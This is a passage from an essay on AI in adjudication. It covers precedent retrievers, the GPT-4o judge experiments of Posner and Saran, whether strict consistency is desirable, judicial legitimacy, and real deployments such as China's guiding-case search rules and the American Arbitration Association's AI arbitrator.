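Judges' choice of precedents may also be partly personal. *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024) links the cases judges cite early in their careers to how they decide. A retriever trained on citations could therefore learn some judges' habits along with the law.

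### Whether resemblance is the right goal

In the war crimes appeal, the argument for a system that follows precedent more strictly than judges do is that two defendants who had done the same things should not get different results because one is more likeable. Posner and Saran also discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model given the same information could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime, partly because many judges had considered other factors. A system that copied those judges would also have departed from the law.

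Consistency has its own value, because people can plan around decisions they can predict. Katz and Zamir found that the models' answers varied far less than the humans' did. But an article from Harvard Law School, *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, describes more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude about interpreting legal texts, in which the answers were inconsistent over time. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with the same random seeds, 24 of the decisions changed.

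Applying rules strictly sometimes produces results nobody intended. If Ana had signed the mechanic's note during a medical emergency, without a chance to read it, a judge might look for a way around the usual effect of a signature. Judges who do this in many cases can gradually improve the law. A system that never departs from a rule gives later courts no such attempts to build on, and it keeps applying bad rules.

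Posner and Saran are inclined to side with the professional judges. They argue that because GPT-4o decided like the students, it must be the worse judge, unless students are better judges than professionals. But resembling the students in one respect doesn't show that GPT-4o resembles them in others. Professional judges may be better than students at finding facts, managing a trial and recognising when a rule produces a bad result, and still be more prone to favour a likeable defendant.

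Whether strictness is better probably depends on the dispute. It is easier to defend when the rule is clear, the stakes are low and a human can correct the result. Posner and Saran imagine AI deciding routine disputes of this kind, subject to review by human judges. Strictness is harder to defend under an open standard, which requires judgment, because a model may give the same answer every time.

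### What a retriever cannot supply

Besides finding and following precedents, a judge hears both sides. In the experiments, researchers had written briefs for each party, so the models did not have to discover what was in dispute. A retriever searches with whatever description it receives. If Ana writes that description, she may leave out the note she signed, and the system will look for cases about unlocked property. The mechanic's lawyer would produce the note and cite the garage case. Designers can require briefs from both sides, but then the lawyers do much of the work of selecting precedents.

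Some disputes have no precedent. If the coat decision did not exist, a retriever would still return its closest matches, because every ranking has a top result, and a predictor could still average their outcomes. In Horty's models, the judge would be free to decide either way. The judge would have to choose a rule, knowing that it would apply to every other repair shop, and consider its effects on prices, insurance and the care that shops take. The judge could draw arguments from earlier cases, but those cases could not settle which rule to choose.

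Overruling is harder still for a system that treats earlier decisions as its reasons. When the Strasbourg court changed its position on detention in 1990, a model that always followed the closest precedent would have reached the opposite result, because the earlier case supported it. Language models can write an argument for overruling a case, and a well-designed system could flag precedents that later judges have criticised. But only particular courts have the power to overrule, however good a system's argument is.

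A common law judge's decision also affects people outside the case, since a higher court's ruling against Ana would bind lower courts in later customers' cases. Posner and Saran doubt that politicians or voters would accept such rulings from a machine they could not influence through appointments. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner added that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure. He wanted a human to decide cases that could go either way "so we can argue about it".

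*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can produce words, but turning them into a legitimate interpretation of the law takes something more. It objects that supporters of language models have not plausibly explained what that is.

These objections apply most strongly to a system that issues the decision itself. Judges already rely on unelected clerks for research and drafting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey* describes a nationally representative experiment in which Kenyans considered an AI clerk's influence on the outcome no less legitimate than a human clerk's. But public acceptance does not show that a judge can detect a clerk's mistakes, and a judge who signs a draft remains responsible for it.

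### Use in courts and arbitration

Courts have so far used these tools mainly to assist judges. In 2023 Lord Justice Colin Birss of the English Court of Appeal publicly described using generative AI to help draft judicial opinions (Avery, 2026). In the United States, a federal appeals judge asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The judge found the answer helpful and disclosed it, although that question did not decide the case. According to the University of Chicago Law School, surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way.

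In 2020 China's Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions that required judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, for example when no clear rule covered the dispute. Judges had to refer to the "guiding cases" that the court itself had selected, unless newer law conflicted with them, and could consider other similar cases. If a party relied on a guiding case, the judgment had to state whether the court had followed it and why. A retriever can help with the search, but the judge still has to answer the party's argument.

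Arbitration, in which the parties agree to use a private decision-maker instead of a court, has gone further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), participation is voluntary, and the parties first confirm that the system has understood their submissions. A human arbitrator then reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and authorises the award.

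The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases, according to *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the system in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) as applying past decision-making and a standard rulebook to the facts of a new case. Neither description mentions the system naming the past awards that a proposed outcome relies on. As of March 2026, the system had not issued its first award, so its performance in real disputes was unknown.

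The association has since added a Resolution Simulator, which it introduced in *AAA® Wins Legalweek Leaders in Tech Law Award for the AI Arbitrator*. One party can submit its case and receive a non-binding simulated decision. This may help that party decide whether to settle, but the simulator works without the other side's account.

Arbitration avoids part of the problem of authority, because the parties consent and an award normally binds only them. The law may still require a human arbitrator to approve the award. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, a legal scholar questions whether US courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

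An arbitration award may not stand if the arbitrator signed it but left the reasoning to an AI system. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. Invented cases can reveal such reliance, but it is much harder to detect when the citations are real and the reasons are well written.
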